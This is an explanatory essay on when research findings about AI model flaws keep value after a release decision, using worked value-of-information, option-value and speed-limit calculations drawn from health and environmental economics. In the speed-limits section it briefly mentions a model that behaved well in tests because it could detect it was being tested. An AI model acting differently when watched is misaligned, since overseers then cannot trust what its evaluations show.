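# Why late information keeps value when AI decisions are sequential and revisable

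## The deadline argument and the reply to it

In decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, the value of information is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if the person making it learns some fact first. People who work on the risks of AI use this concept, often without naming it, when they ask whether a study will be ready in time for a model release, a vote or a round of grants. Some adopt the deadline framing, which assumes that research on a decision loses all or nearly all its value once the decision is made. The reply is that most decisions about AI are sequential, meaning that they belong to a series in which later decisions can draw on what people learned after earlier ones. Many are also revisable, meaning that people can change them later for a net gain.

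Suppose a group of outside researchers wants to know whether a new language model has a serious flaw, such as helping with a cyberattack when the user presents the request as homework. The developer releases the model in May. The researchers finish in June and find that the flaw is real. According to the deadline argument, they wasted their work, or nearly all of it. Putting numbers on the May decision helps show where that conclusion comes from.

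### One decision, made once

Health economists use this kind of calculation to judge whether another clinical trial is worth paying for. *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis* (Claxton, Neumann and colleagues, 2001) explains that information is valuable because it reduces the expected loss from a wrong choice, which is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the loss that would result.

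Say the developer puts the chance of a serious flaw at 30%. Releasing a sound model is worth +10, in whatever unit the developer uses to weigh benefit against harm. Releasing a flawed one is worth −20, and holding the model back is worth 0. With nothing more to go on, a release is worth on average

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

which is slightly better than holding, so the developer releases. If the developer could learn the truth first, it would release a sound model and hold a flawed one, for an average of

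0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The information is therefore worth 7 − 1 = 6. This equals the expected loss it prevents, since a developer that releases without it is wrong 30% of the time and loses 20 each time, and 0.3 × 20 = 6.

This 6 is the expected value of perfect information, the value of learning the true answer with certainty. No real study delivers certainty, so 6 is the most any study of the question can be worth to that decision. A study that catches 80% of flaws and never raises a false alarm would be worth 4.8. The limit is lower when the right choice is already fairly clear. If the chance of a flaw were 1%, the developer would release anyway and almost always be right, so perfect information would be worth only 0.2.

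If the same finding arrives a day after the release, it is worth 0 when the release is the only decision and is final, because nothing the developer learns can change what happens. The arithmetic is sound, but people disagree about how often both conditions hold.

### The case for the deadline

The deadline framing reflects a real constraint. Researchers have limited hours, and an hour spent on a finding that arrives too late for its decision can't go to one that might arrive in time. How much this matters depends on how the value of work changes with its date. Two papers from the mid-2010s tried to work this out for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

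In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when a given amount of work does the most good in an effort lasting decades. One reason to wait is that people see distant threats poorly, so someone who works early may choose the wrong risk, or the wrong part of it, or do what others would have done anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness, and thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time of writing had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

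Other effects favour acting early. Steering a field away from a wrong course does more good the sooner it happens. Lasting improvements to people's skills or to an organisation bring benefits for longer if they come early, and an hour spent early on recruiting could yield a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has serial depth, meaning each stage has to wait for the one before it, so extra staff at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord's essay therefore gives the deadline framing partial support at most. Work aimed at changing a field's direction does lose value with each year of delay, but the loss is gradual, and nearsightedness is a reason to wait.

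A sharper version came the next year. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, started from the fact that nobody knows when the safety problem of roughly human-level AI will need a solution. He compared two cases: "soon", within 20 years, and "later", 20 to 70 years away. Where nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work that goes into it, so an extra unit of work adds less the more work there already is. In the simplified model, the value of an extra unit on problem X is

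p(X) × n(X) / r(X)

where p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will prove to be, and r is the total work that people will put in before they need the solution.

The probability that AI comes soon is small, but so is the total effort that will have gone into preparing for that case, because there will have been little time. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median guesses were that the soon case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that total effort on the later case would be ten times as large. Multiplying these ratios makes an extra unit of work on the soon case about three times as valuable as one on the later case. In a second model, which counted only how work today attracts more work in the future, work on the later case was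 about 1.5 times as valuable.

The inputs are uncertain. For two of the three ratios he had five guesses each, and multiplying all the lowest guesses together gives about 0.1, while the highest give about 150. He said that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. The reasoning holds up better than the number. Only people working now can do anything about problems that come early, while many people will get a chance to work on problems that come late.

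The formula also assumes a deadline. r stops at the moment when people need a solution, so the model leaves out any work done after that. This is reasonable for Cotton-Barratt's subject, because no one would be left to use a safety method that arrived after an existential catastrophe. The deadline argument is strongest for steps whose effects no later decision can undo. The release of one more language model may or may not be such a step, and anyone who applies the assumption to it has to show that it is.

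By 2025 the argument had turned into practical advice. In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, Alex Lintz (2025) pointed to shorter forecasts of the time left before AI matches people at most work, heavy spending on data centres and several other changes, and judged that together they made many existing strategies for governing AI obsolete. The resulting advice was to discount heavily any plan that needs several years of work. If progress turns out slow, people can usually start the slow projects later with little loss, but if it turns out fast, only what they do now will count. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) concedes that short timelines get less attention and carry more danger, but objects that some work useful only in slower scenarios still has to begin early, which weakens the case for putting it off.

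### The reply

The reply accepts the arithmetic but rejects the description of the decision as final. Claxton and colleagues studied the drug donepezil. The clinical trial behind it had followed patients for only 24 weeks, and the earlier analysis they built on had found that the largest uncertainty was how long the benefit lasts. They separated the question of whether doctors should adopt the drug on existing evidence from the question of whether researchers should gather more evidence to inform the same choice in future. The second question still matters after adoption because new patients keep arriving and doctors have to choose again.

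Some findings are bound to be late. *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a historian of science. Early in the life of a technology, people know too little about its harms to control them, because the harms only become evident as people deploy the technology and build it into social and economic life. By then, control is harder. In the case of the May release, some flaws will show up only after millions of people have used the model, and working faster beforehand would not have found them. Acting on those flaws will also be harder by then, so the dilemma gives some support to both the deadline argument and the reply to it.

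A finding that misses its decision can still have an effect through four channels:

1. the next decision of the same kind
2. the reversal or repair of the first decision
3. its implementation and enforcement
4. the choices of other actors.

The developer in the example will probably release another model. A model generation is one major release and the training, testing and release decisions that go with it. If the flaw came from a training method that the developer plans to reuse, a result that came a month late for one generation will be available early in the next. If the next model works differently, the developer may learn nothing from the result.

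Reversing a decision can recover much of the information's original value even when no successor model is expected. Suppose the harm of 20 from a flawed model builds up evenly over a year of use, and the developer withdraws the model after a month at no cost. About 1.7 of the harm has occurred by then, and the withdrawal prevents the other 18.3. Since the model has a 30% chance of being flawed, the late finding is worth about 5.5, compared with 6 if it had arrived on time. If withdrawal costs 5, the late finding is worth about 4. It is worth nothing if all the harm occurs in the first weeks, or if the harm comes through copies of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published) that nobody can recall.

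People easily overlook implementation because it rarely has a set date. After a release, staff still decide which customers get access, what misuse to monitor for and when to suspend an account, and they can learn from the June study what to look for. Similarly, officials have to turn a new law into guidance and then enforce it. A frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, has little effect until someone chooses the tests. These choices are smaller than the original one, so a finding that would have stopped the release may, if it comes later, only tighten its terms.

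Other actors never faced the May deadline. A rival with a similar model due in September can use the study, as can a company deciding whether to buy access. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir_Nesov (2025) extends the idea to users who do not exist yet. He argues that AI systems may soon do much of the research on AI safety themselves, and that even a hopelessly incomplete line of human work would help people direct them. In a comment on the post, Charbel-Raphaël replied that short timelines still cut the usefulness of such work by probably a factor of ten, since the same hours could go to the safety of existing systems or to policy. Neither offered data. A tenfold loss would support much of the deadline argument, but the work would still have some value.

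### What would settle it

The value of a late finding depends on three quantities. The first is the number of decisions that remain, including new releases, reversals, enforcement choices and the choices of other actors. Someone who expects one release before a point of no return should value the June study very differently from someone who expects ten, even if they agree about everything else.

The value of late information also depends on the carry-over rate, which is the chance that the next decision is still open and the finding still applies to it. A result about one model's quirks may be useless within a model generation, while a result about a widely used training method could hold for several.

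The last is uptake, the chance that a decision-maker who could use a finding does use it. Nikola Jurkovic commented under Vladimir_Nesov's post that AI systems are unlikely to pursue a line of research that the leaders of the company running them do not respect, in which case the early human work was probably for nothing. Another commenter, johnswentworth, answered that outsiders could pursue it themselves as long as at least one leading company keeps selling access to its best models. Low uptake also lowers the value of research that arrives on time. The finding in the example was worth 6 before the release only if the developer was certain to hold back a model it knew to be flawed. If there is an even chance that the developer would release the model anyway, the finding is worth 3 on the day before the release.

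## What a late finding is worth when the decision comes round again

The finding about the flaw was worth 6 before the May release and nothing after it, assuming the release was final and no other model followed. A further calculation gives its value when the developer can withdraw the model or later releases another. The numbers are made up for illustration.

### Withdrawing the model

Suppose the researchers finish halfway through the model's life. With the harm building up evenly, as before, 10 of the loss of 20 is still to come. If withdrawal costs 2, the finding is worth

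0.3 × (10 − 2) = 2.4

or 40% of what it was worth before the release. A finding that came a quarter of the way through would be worth 3.9, and one that came three quarters of the way through 0.9. Once nine tenths of the model's life has passed, the remaining harm is no larger than the cost of withdrawal, and the developer might as well leave the model on sale.

Health services face the same problem with new treatments. When a treatment looks worthwhile but the evidence is uncertain, a service can adopt it without further study, adopt it and run a trial, or delay the decision and run the trial first. Eckermann and Willan (2007) compared these options in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (health technology assessment). They showed that a trial is worth less after adoption if reversing the decision costs something, because some results that would have prevented adoption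 are not bad enough to justify the expense of dropping the treatment.

The developer has the same options. If it releases the model and withdraws a flawed one at the halfway point, it gets on average

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10 − 2) = 3.4

If the developer waits for the study and then sells a sound model for the remaining half of its life, it gets 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Waiting is slightly better here, but if withdrawal cost 1 instead of 2, releasing first would be better, at 3.7. Either way the study is useful, even though it arrives six months after the developer could have released the model.

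### The next release

This example ignores withdrawal and assumes that the developer keeps releasing models. After each release, the developer has a 90% chance of facing another decision of the same kind. The finding has an 80% chance of still applying to the next model, perhaps because the developer trained it in the same way. If these chances are independent, the carry-over rate is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

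A finding that arrives before May is worth 6 on the May decision, 0.72 × 6 = 4.3 on the next one, 0.72 × 0.72 × 6 = 3.1 on the one after that, and so on. Over an endless series the total is

6 + 6 × 0.72 + 6 × 0.72² + … = 6 / (1 − 0.72) = 21.4

A finding that misses the May decision loses only the first term, so it is worth 15.4. If it misses the next decision too, it is worth 11.1, and if it misses three, 8.0. Each missed decision reduces the remaining value by 28%.

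Even in an endless series, a carry-over rate of 0.72 means the finding applies to only about 3.6 decisions on average, counting the first. Stopping the series after three further decisions lowers both totals and makes the delay more serious, because the missed decision is then a larger share of the whole.

| Further decisions | Carry-over rate | Value if on time | Value if it misses the first decision | Share lost |
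|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.0 | 0 | 100% |
| Endless series | 0.2 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 80% |
| Three | 0.72 | 15.7 | 9.7 | 38% |
| Endless series | 0.72 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 28% |

The loss from the delay is 6 in every row. The deadline framing is exactly right when there are no further decisions, and close to right at a carry-over rate of 0.2. A rate that low might suit a finding that one model reacts oddly to a particular phrase, since the next round of training will probably remove the reaction.

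The values of withdrawal and repetition also add together. If the finding arrives halfway through the first model's life and the developer can still withdraw that model at a loss of 2, the finding is worth 2.4 + 15.4 = 17.8, which is 17% less than if it had arrived on time.

The deadline argument depends on researchers' time being scarce, so a late study should be compared with whatever else they could be doing. If two questions are otherwise alike, they should take the one they can answer in time. But a finding that misses the first of many decisions is worth more (15.4) than a timely finding about an equally important one-off decision (6), so studies can't be ranked by finish date alone.

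The carry-over rate also affects how much researchers should hurry. Suppose they have time for only one study. A quick study would finish before the May decision and catch half of all flaws, while a thorough one would finish too late for May but catch 80%. Neither would raise false alarms. Over the endless series with a carry-over rate of 0.72, the thorough study is worth 12.3 and the quick one 10.7. With only three further decisions, they are worth about the same, 7.7 for the thorough study and 7.8 for the quick one. At a carry-over rate of 0.2, the quick study is worth about three times as much as the thorough one, and with no further decisions the thorough study is worth nothing.

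### Changing the assumptions

The calculation so far treats every decision as equally important. Later models may matter more, because more people use them or because they can do more damage. If the stakes grow by 20% with each release, each term in the sum is 0.72 × 1.2 = 0.864 times the one before it. A timely finding is then worth 44.1 and one that misses the first decision is worth 38.1, so the delay reduces its value by only 14%. If the stakes grew by 39% or more per release, the endless sum would be infinite, and it would only make sense to count a limited number of decisions. If the stakes double with each release and three decisions follow the first, the values are 45.0 and 39.0.

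These results favour late research, but they don't account for the fact that the changes that make the next model more powerful may well make it less like the one the researchers tested. If the stakes double and the chance that the finding applies falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the two changes cancel out and the delay again reduces the finding's value by 28%.

The developer may also find the flaw without the study. Suppose that each round of use has a 30% chance of exposing it, for example through customer complaints or an actual cyberattack. After that, the developer would know to hold back models with the flaw, and the study would add nothing. The study is useful in the next round only if the flaw has stayed hidden, so the effective rate falls to

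0.72 × 0.7 = 0.504

A timely finding is now worth 12.1, and one that misses the first decision is worth 6.1, about half as much. This seriously qualifies the reply. It also suggests preferring late studies of harms that are slow or that nobody would trace back to the model. Those studies add more, because a flaw that causes obvious trouble for many users will probably come to light anyway.

Low uptake doesn't necessarily increase the share of a finding's value lost to delay. If the developer acts on the finding half the time, a timely finding is worth 10.7 and a late one 7.7, so the delay still reduces the value by 28%. The percentage is the same if uptake starts low and builds up after publication, as long as publishing one release later delays the whole build-up by one release.

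A late finding loses more value if developers are less likely to act on it because it is late. People who have just released a model may not want to hear that they made a mistake, and by then they will have customers who depend on the model. If the developer acts on half of timely findings but only a quarter of late ones, the values are 10.7 and 3.9, so the delay removes 64% of the value. Developers could also be more likely to act on a late finding, if they are too busy before a release to read anything new and have more time afterwards.

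Nobody knows the carry-over rate in advance either, and using an average rate can understate what a late finding is worth. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.54 or 0.9, which averages 0.72. A finding that misses the first decision is worth 7.0 at the low rate and 54 at the high one. The average of those values is 30.5, about twice the 15.4 calculated from a rate of 0.72. Almost all of the difference comes from decisions far in the future. Over only three further decisions, the average value is 10.3, compared with 9.7 at a rate of 0.72, so someone who doubts that the series will last long can ignore this effect.

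### How health economists count later decisions

Adding up the value of information over later decisions is standard in health economics. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) sets out good practice for ISPOR, a professional society for health economists. It points out that information has value every time someone makes the choice it informs. Its worked example compares three treatments. On current evidence, one is best on average, giving 13 units of health per patient, but it is the wrong choice in three of five equally likely scenarios. A doctor who knew which scenario was true could achieve 15 units on average, so perfect information is worth 2 units per patient.

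If 100 patients a year face this choice for five years, the total value is 943 units. It would be 1,000 without the discount that health economists apply to later benefits. At $50,000 per unit, the total is worth $47 million, so research on the question can't be worthwhile if it costs more than that.

The companion guidance for analysts, by Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, gives the general formula. The population value of information is

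value per person × the sum, from t = 0 to T, of Iₜ / (1 + d)ᵗ

where Iₜ is the number of new patients who face the choice in period t, T is the time horizon over which the information stays useful, and d is the discount rate per period. The calculation for the AI developer has the same form, with one decision per period and no final period. A carry-over rate of 0.72 has the same effect on the sum as a discount rate of 39% per release. To allow for a finding that misses the first decision, one starts the sum at t = 1 instead of t = 0.

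A small value per decision can add up to a large total. For the Alzheimer's drug donepezil, Claxton and colleagues estimated that perfect information would be worth $339 million to the United States. The value per patient was only about $390, but they counted about 872,000 current and future patients, after discounting, over an assumed useful life for the drug of 2 to 8 years. Once researchers have produced a result, doctors can use it for every patient at no additional cost.

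That analysis is also relevant to choosing between a quick study and a slow one. Learning how long the drug's benefit lasts, which would take a trial with long follow-up, was worth up to $270 million. A more precise estimate of its effect within the 24 weeks covered by the first trial was worth up to $84 million. Adding patients to a short trial could not have shown how long the benefit lasts.

Figures like these overstate the value of a slow trial if they include patients whom doctors will treat before the results are out. Earlier calculations had excluded only the patients who took part in the trial. Eckermann and Willan, in *Time and Expected Value of Sample Information Wait for No Patient*, argued that analysts should also exclude everyone treated outside it while researchers recruit participants, follow them up and analyse the data. These patients are the medical counterpart of the missed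 May release. Excluding them lowers the value of every trial and favours smaller ones, but it leaves whatever value the research has for later patients.

A trial proposed in Britain shows roughly how much value a late finding can keep. In the thesis *Practical Methods to Support Research Prioritisation Decisions*, Glynn (2019) examined a plan to test whether patients with brain injuries should receive blood thinners early or late. The trial would take 5 years to report, and Glynn judged that its results might stay useful over a 15-year horizon, because standard practice in this field seems to change slowly. At the thesis's discount rate of 3.5% a year, about 61% of the value over those 15 years comes after the trial reports. The wait removes more than a third of the potential benefit, which is a good reason to run the trial faster if possible, but not to cancel it.

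A late finding from a medical trial helps people who develop the condition after the results come out. It also helps existing patients, but only if doctors can change their treatment. Likewise, if an AI developer can't withdraw its current model, a late finding can affect only its later releases.

Glynn also describes how some doctors gave corticosteroids to patients with serious head injuries for years without knowing whether the drugs helped. Pooled results from 19 trials suggested that the drugs lowered the odds of death by 7%, but the plausible range ran from a 29% reduction to an 18% increase. About 8,800 people a year in Britain had such injuries, and removing the uncertainty would have averted up to 39 deaths a year on average. A new trial could have helped whenever it reported, because each further year without an answer risked more avoidable deaths. In 2005, a large trial called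 CRASH found that corticosteroids increased the risk of death.

The same case shows that higher uptake is not always better. Before CRASH, only about 12% of the patients received corticosteroids. The evidence then available suggested that persuading doctors to give them to everyone would avert 147 deaths a year, nearly four times the benefit of perfect information. But the drugs turned out to be harmful, so a successful campaign would have killed people, and doctors might have been slow to abandon a treatment they had just adopted. Higher uptake magnifies the effect of a finding whether it is right or wrong, which is another reason to want the better study even when it comes later.

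### How long a finding stays useful

The time horizon is the hardest number to choose in these calculations. Fenwick and colleagues observed that published studies tend to report results for one year and then for 10 to 20 years, without a clear reason for either, although the choice can greatly affect the answer. They recommend that analysts justify their horizon and show results for others. By that standard, someone who calls a study of an AI model too late should say how many decisions they are counting and why.

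Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008) argued in *The Half-Life of Truth* that a fixed horizon stands in for changes that analysts expect but have not described, such as new treatments, new prices and new evidence. A horizon of ten years treats a finding as fully useful for ten years and useless after that. This can happen if, for example, a sudden change in price settles which treatment to use. An infinite horizon is correct if nothing ever changes. Most cases lie between these extremes, so Philips and colleagues built a model that represented the changes directly.

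In the model, the value of information about the whole decision could rise or fall over time, while the value of what current research could find out tended to fall. Likewise, in the AI example, a developer may have more at stake two models from now and need information more than ever, but much of what it needs to know may concern abilities that the May model never had. Growing stakes therefore raise the value of research in general more than the value of a study that already exists.

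The deadline framing assumes a horizon of one decision. That would be correct if the developer permanently abandoned the training method the week after release. A carry-over rate is more accurate when methods change gradually. With a rate of 0.72, a finding loses half its value after about two missed releases, and with a rate of 0.2, it loses 80% after one.

Drugs stay in use for much longer than that. In *Historical Lifetimes of Drugs in England*, Hoyle estimated that 455 drugs launched between 1981 and 2007 had a median lifetime of 46 years and a mean of 57. Under certain assumptions, the population value of information about a drug was 21 times its value for one year. In an endless series, this would imply a carry-over rate of about 0.95 a year, so a study arriving a year late would lose only about 5% of its value. The equivalent ratio in the AI example is 3.6, the total of 21.4 divided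 by the 6 from a single decision.

The drug figures are less certain than they look. The median of 46 years comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the data, because no drug launched in 1981 or later could have been on sale that long when Hoyle did the analysis. The confidence interval runs from 35 to 60 years, and *Accounting for the drug life cycle and future drug prices* puts the lifetime of a new drug in the UK at 33 years. A finding about a drug may also lose its value long before the drug leaves the market, because a better drug can make the old comparison irrelevant. Even so, a horizon of decades is plausible for many drugs, but it would be hard to defend for any single AI model.

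A developer may replace an AI model after only a year or two, and a finding about that model alone then stops being useful. A finding about a training method can also apply to later models. If it has an 80% chance of applying to each new model, the method lasts for five model generations on average. If the chance is 20%, the average is 1.25. Researchers who expect to be late can make their findings more likely to still apply by testing several models that share a method, so that the results are evidence about the method as well as the current model.

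The effect of the pace of releases also depends on what makes findings go out of date. Suppose each release brings the same 28% chance that the series ends or the finding stops applying. If a developer releases a model every six months, a study that is a year late misses two decisions and loses 48% of its value. If it releases one every three months, the same study misses four and loses 73%. But developers might change their methods only every few years, however many models they release in between. If the chance is 28% per year instead, a study that is a year late loses 28% of its value at any pace, and with faster releases it can inform more decisions while it still applies.

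## Theory of decisions that cannot be undone

The developer could withdraw the May model, though with some loss, because it ran the model on its own servers. If it published the model's weights (its trained parameters), it could not recall them. Economists have studied irreversible choices like this since the 1970s, mostly about the use of forests and valleys, and their models show when a finding can still help.

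### The two-period model

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year set out the standard model. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) restated it in simpler notation. In this model, an owner of wild land can develop it or leave it alone in each of two periods, but development is permanent. The owner knows from the start what the land will yield in the first period, but learns what it will be worth in the second only between the two periods.

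Their partly hypothetical example was a mountain region of Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. Developing the region would bring future benefits of $3.1 billion on average, compared with $0.8 billion for preserving it. The chance to find out whether the plant was useful still added $0.33 billion to the value of preservation. The owner should therefore develop at once only if development brought at least $0.33 billion more than preservation in the first period alone.

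The decision about the weights works the same way. As before, the chance of a serious flaw is 30%, a sound model is worth +10 and a flawed one −20. Between the two periods, a study will show whether the model is flawed. Not publishing in the first period lowers the developer's payoff by 2, whatever it does later, perhaps because outside programmers start building on a rival's model.

| Plan | Value |
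|---|---|
| Publish now | 1 |
| Wait for the study, then publish only a sound model | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| Wait with no study coming, then publish anyway | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Never publish | −2 |

The developer should wait if the study is coming and publish at once if it is not. The prospect of learning from the study raises the value of waiting from −1 to 5. This difference of 6 is the quasi-option value, the value of what the developer will learn by delaying an irreversible step.

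A permanent step isn't always worth delaying. By waiting, the developer avoids a loss of 20 if the model is flawed but loses 2 whether or not it is, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is above 10%. A developer that compared only publishing now with never publishing would publish whenever the chance was below 40%. Between 10% and 40%, it would publish when it should have waited.

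The study must also catch at least a third of flaws, assuming it raises no false alarms, to be worth a delay that costs 2. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing when further research cannot reduce the uncertainty. It also notes that waiting can do permanent damage. Governments that put off action on climate change avoid spending money they can't recover, but the warming in the meantime may be irreversible too.

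Fisher and Hanemann proved that the prospect of learning favours waiting, but only for all-or-nothing choices. The result can fail when people can choose how far to go. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now for more later.

### Two kinds of option value

Business investment raises the same problem. Pindyck (1990) observed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that firms usually can't recover the money they invest but can often delay investing until they know more about prices and costs. In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared the chance to invest with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. Their option value is the most a firm can expect if it may invest now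 or later, minus the most it can expect if it must invest now or never. For the developer, that is 5 − 1 = 4.

The quasi-option value was 6. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) argued that quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck option value were equivalent. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) showed that they measure different things. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to a developer that will wait anyway, while the Dixit-Pindyck value is the developer's gain from being allowed to wait, compared with the best it could do without that option.

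In this example the two differ by 2 because a developer that expected to learn nothing would publish at once and get 1, rather than wait and get −1. Fisher's algebra cancels the value of acting now from both sides, which is valid only if the decision-maker would wait even with nothing to learn.

Traeger relates the quasi-option value to the Dixit-Pindyck value through two other quantities. The net present value is the gain from publishing now rather than never, which here is 1 − (−2) = 3. The simple option value is the gain from being able to publish in the second period without having learned anything, which is −1 − (−2) = 1. The developer should wait if the quasi-option value and the simple option value together exceed the net present value. Here they total 6 + 1 = 7, which exceeds 3 by 4, and that excess is the Dixit-Pindyck value.

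The distinction matters when waiting reduces the payoff by a larger amount. If the reduction is 6.5 instead of 2, waiting for the study is worth only 0.5, so the developer should publish now for 1. The quasi-option value is still 6, because a developer that did wait would still gain that much from the study, but the Dixit-Pindyck value is 0. A large quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify holding a model back, and anyone who cites an "option value" in favour of delay should say which one they mean.

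Few researchers have measured these values. According to the OECD chapter, a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified somewhat more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. A survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. Acting at once, instead of taking another year to learn about the benefits, reduced what people would pay by more than 75% of their total willingness to pay.

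With the same numbers, the study's value depends on what the developer has already decided. It is worth 6 to a developer that has chosen to wait. To one that has not yet decided, a promise that the study will arrive between the periods is worth 4, because without that promise the developer would publish and get 1. The study is worth nothing for this decision to a developer that has already published, because late information keeps its value only if the first decision left something to choose.

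Publication still leaves other choices open. The developer must decide whether to publish the weights of its next model, so the carry-over calculation applies to the study as it did after the May release. Other people can also prepare for misuse of the copies. If better defences cost 1 and prevent 5 of the 20 units of harm, a finding that prompts someone to build them is worth 0.3 × (5 − 1) = 1.2. That is a fifth of what the finding was worth to a developer that had waited.

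### Learning by waiting and learning by use

These models assume that people will get the information whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann thought this reasonable for wild land, because people learn what a plant is good for by studying it, not by bulldozing its habitat. The assumption is less reasonable for AI flaws that people can discover only through wide use.

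Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, kept the assumption and applied it to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. If the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. They suggest schools as a possible case, since it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary education even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

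Society learns whether the technology is dangerous only as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes danger slightly less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the technology starts with a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce the chance of danger to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. A sector should adopt the technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, which depends on the chance that the sector would then be unable to switch back. If it could certainly switch back, it should adopt as soon as the new technology is more productive.

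In the model, half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back, and damages would be one to five times a sector's output. The best plan then takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the new technology improves at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, the best plan takes almost 60 years, because the potential harm grows with the technology's abilities and more of the benefit lies far in the future, so a delay now loses relatively little of it. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be small compared with output. These periods are not much use as a timetable because they depend on assumed inputs. The 20% risk, for instance, is double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk.

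They also found that firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the harm. The developer may publish the weights too early for the same reason. Publishing now instead of waiting saves the developer 2 but adds an expected harm of 6. If the developer bears less than a third of the harm, it will publish at once, even though it knows the study is coming and waiting is worth 5 to society, compared with 1 for publishing now.

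Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenged the assumption that waiting is enough to learn. In Gans's model, people discover a harm only by using the technology, and more use makes discovery more likely. Suppose there are two periods, each with the stakes of the May release. The chance of spotting a flaw in the first period equals the scale of use, so half-scale use reveals half of flaws. Payoffs are also proportional to scale.

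If people can reverse adoption, they should start at full scale. That is worth 1 in the first period and 0.7 × 10 = 7 in the second, because by then they know whether to stop. If adoption is permanent, starting at full scale is worth only 2 over both periods. Starting at about 58% of full scale is better, at 3.0, because it reveals many flaws while leaving people free to decide later whether to adopt the rest.

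Learning by use can also justify adopting a technology that is expected to lose value at first. At a 35% chance of a flaw, the technology loses 0.5 per period on average, so nobody should adopt it if they can't learn from using it. If adoption is reversible, using it at full scale in the first period is worth 6.0 overall, because people can drop the technology if it is flawed and keep it otherwise. Even if adoption is permanent, starting at about 46% of full scale is worth 1.0.

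The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well when laboratory conditions match those outside, as with many physical products, and less well when the outcome depends on how people respond. A test might show that a chatbot can write a pupil's essay, but it would not show whether pupils lose interest in writing over several years, or whether personal tutoring from the same chatbot makes up for that.

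### Speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. In each period, the firm chooses how far to develop or deploy the technology. It can raise the level or keep it the same, but it can never lower it. A higher level is better for society if the technology is good and worse if it is bad. Scaling up risks permanent harm, while waiting delays the benefits.

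The two kinds of learning can depend on each other. A side effect may appear only after many people have used the technology for a long time, so neither a large short trial nor a small long one would reveal it. Later evidence can also change how we interpret an earlier result. A model that behaved well in its first tests may look less safe once researchers discover that it could detect it was being tested.

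They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the level the firm may reach in each period. The firm can choose any level up to the cap without paying a tax. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, given everything it knows at the time. Good news lets the cap rise faster and bad news can stop it from rising, but the cap never falls because the firm cannot lower its level.

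For example, a regulator might allow level 3 this year and plan to allow level 5 next year. If a study finds serious harm while the firm is at level 3, the regulator can keep the cap there. The harm from level 3 is permanent, but the regulator avoids the additional harm from levels 4 and 5. If the study comes after the firm reaches level 5, the regulator can only prevent steps beyond that.

Their first theorem states that no other system of limits, taxes or payments based on how far the firm has gone gives society a better worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know how much the firm knows or how much risk the firm wants to take. The theorem assumes that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and that it gains relatively more than society from success or suffers relatively less from failure.

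For society, the worst case is at least as bad as dealing with a firm that knows only what the regulator knows. With such a firm, the regulator can do no better than choose the level itself, which the cap achieves. A firm that knows more may go slower than the cap allows. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any news bad enough to make it hold back is also a good reason for society to want it to.

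The second theorem adds that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy that both offers this guarantee and is one the regulator would never want to abandon later. That is, the regulator could never switch to a policy that does at least as well for society against every possible firm and better against some. A policy with the same cap that also rewarded the firm for moving up towards it might offer the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator would later do better by removing the reward. The speed limit therefore doesn't depend on officials keeping a promise they would come to regret.

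The guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't show that the cap does best on average. The model has only one company, which starts with the same estimate of the danger as the regulator. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a company that is more optimistic than the regulator on the same evidence, or a race between several companies. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

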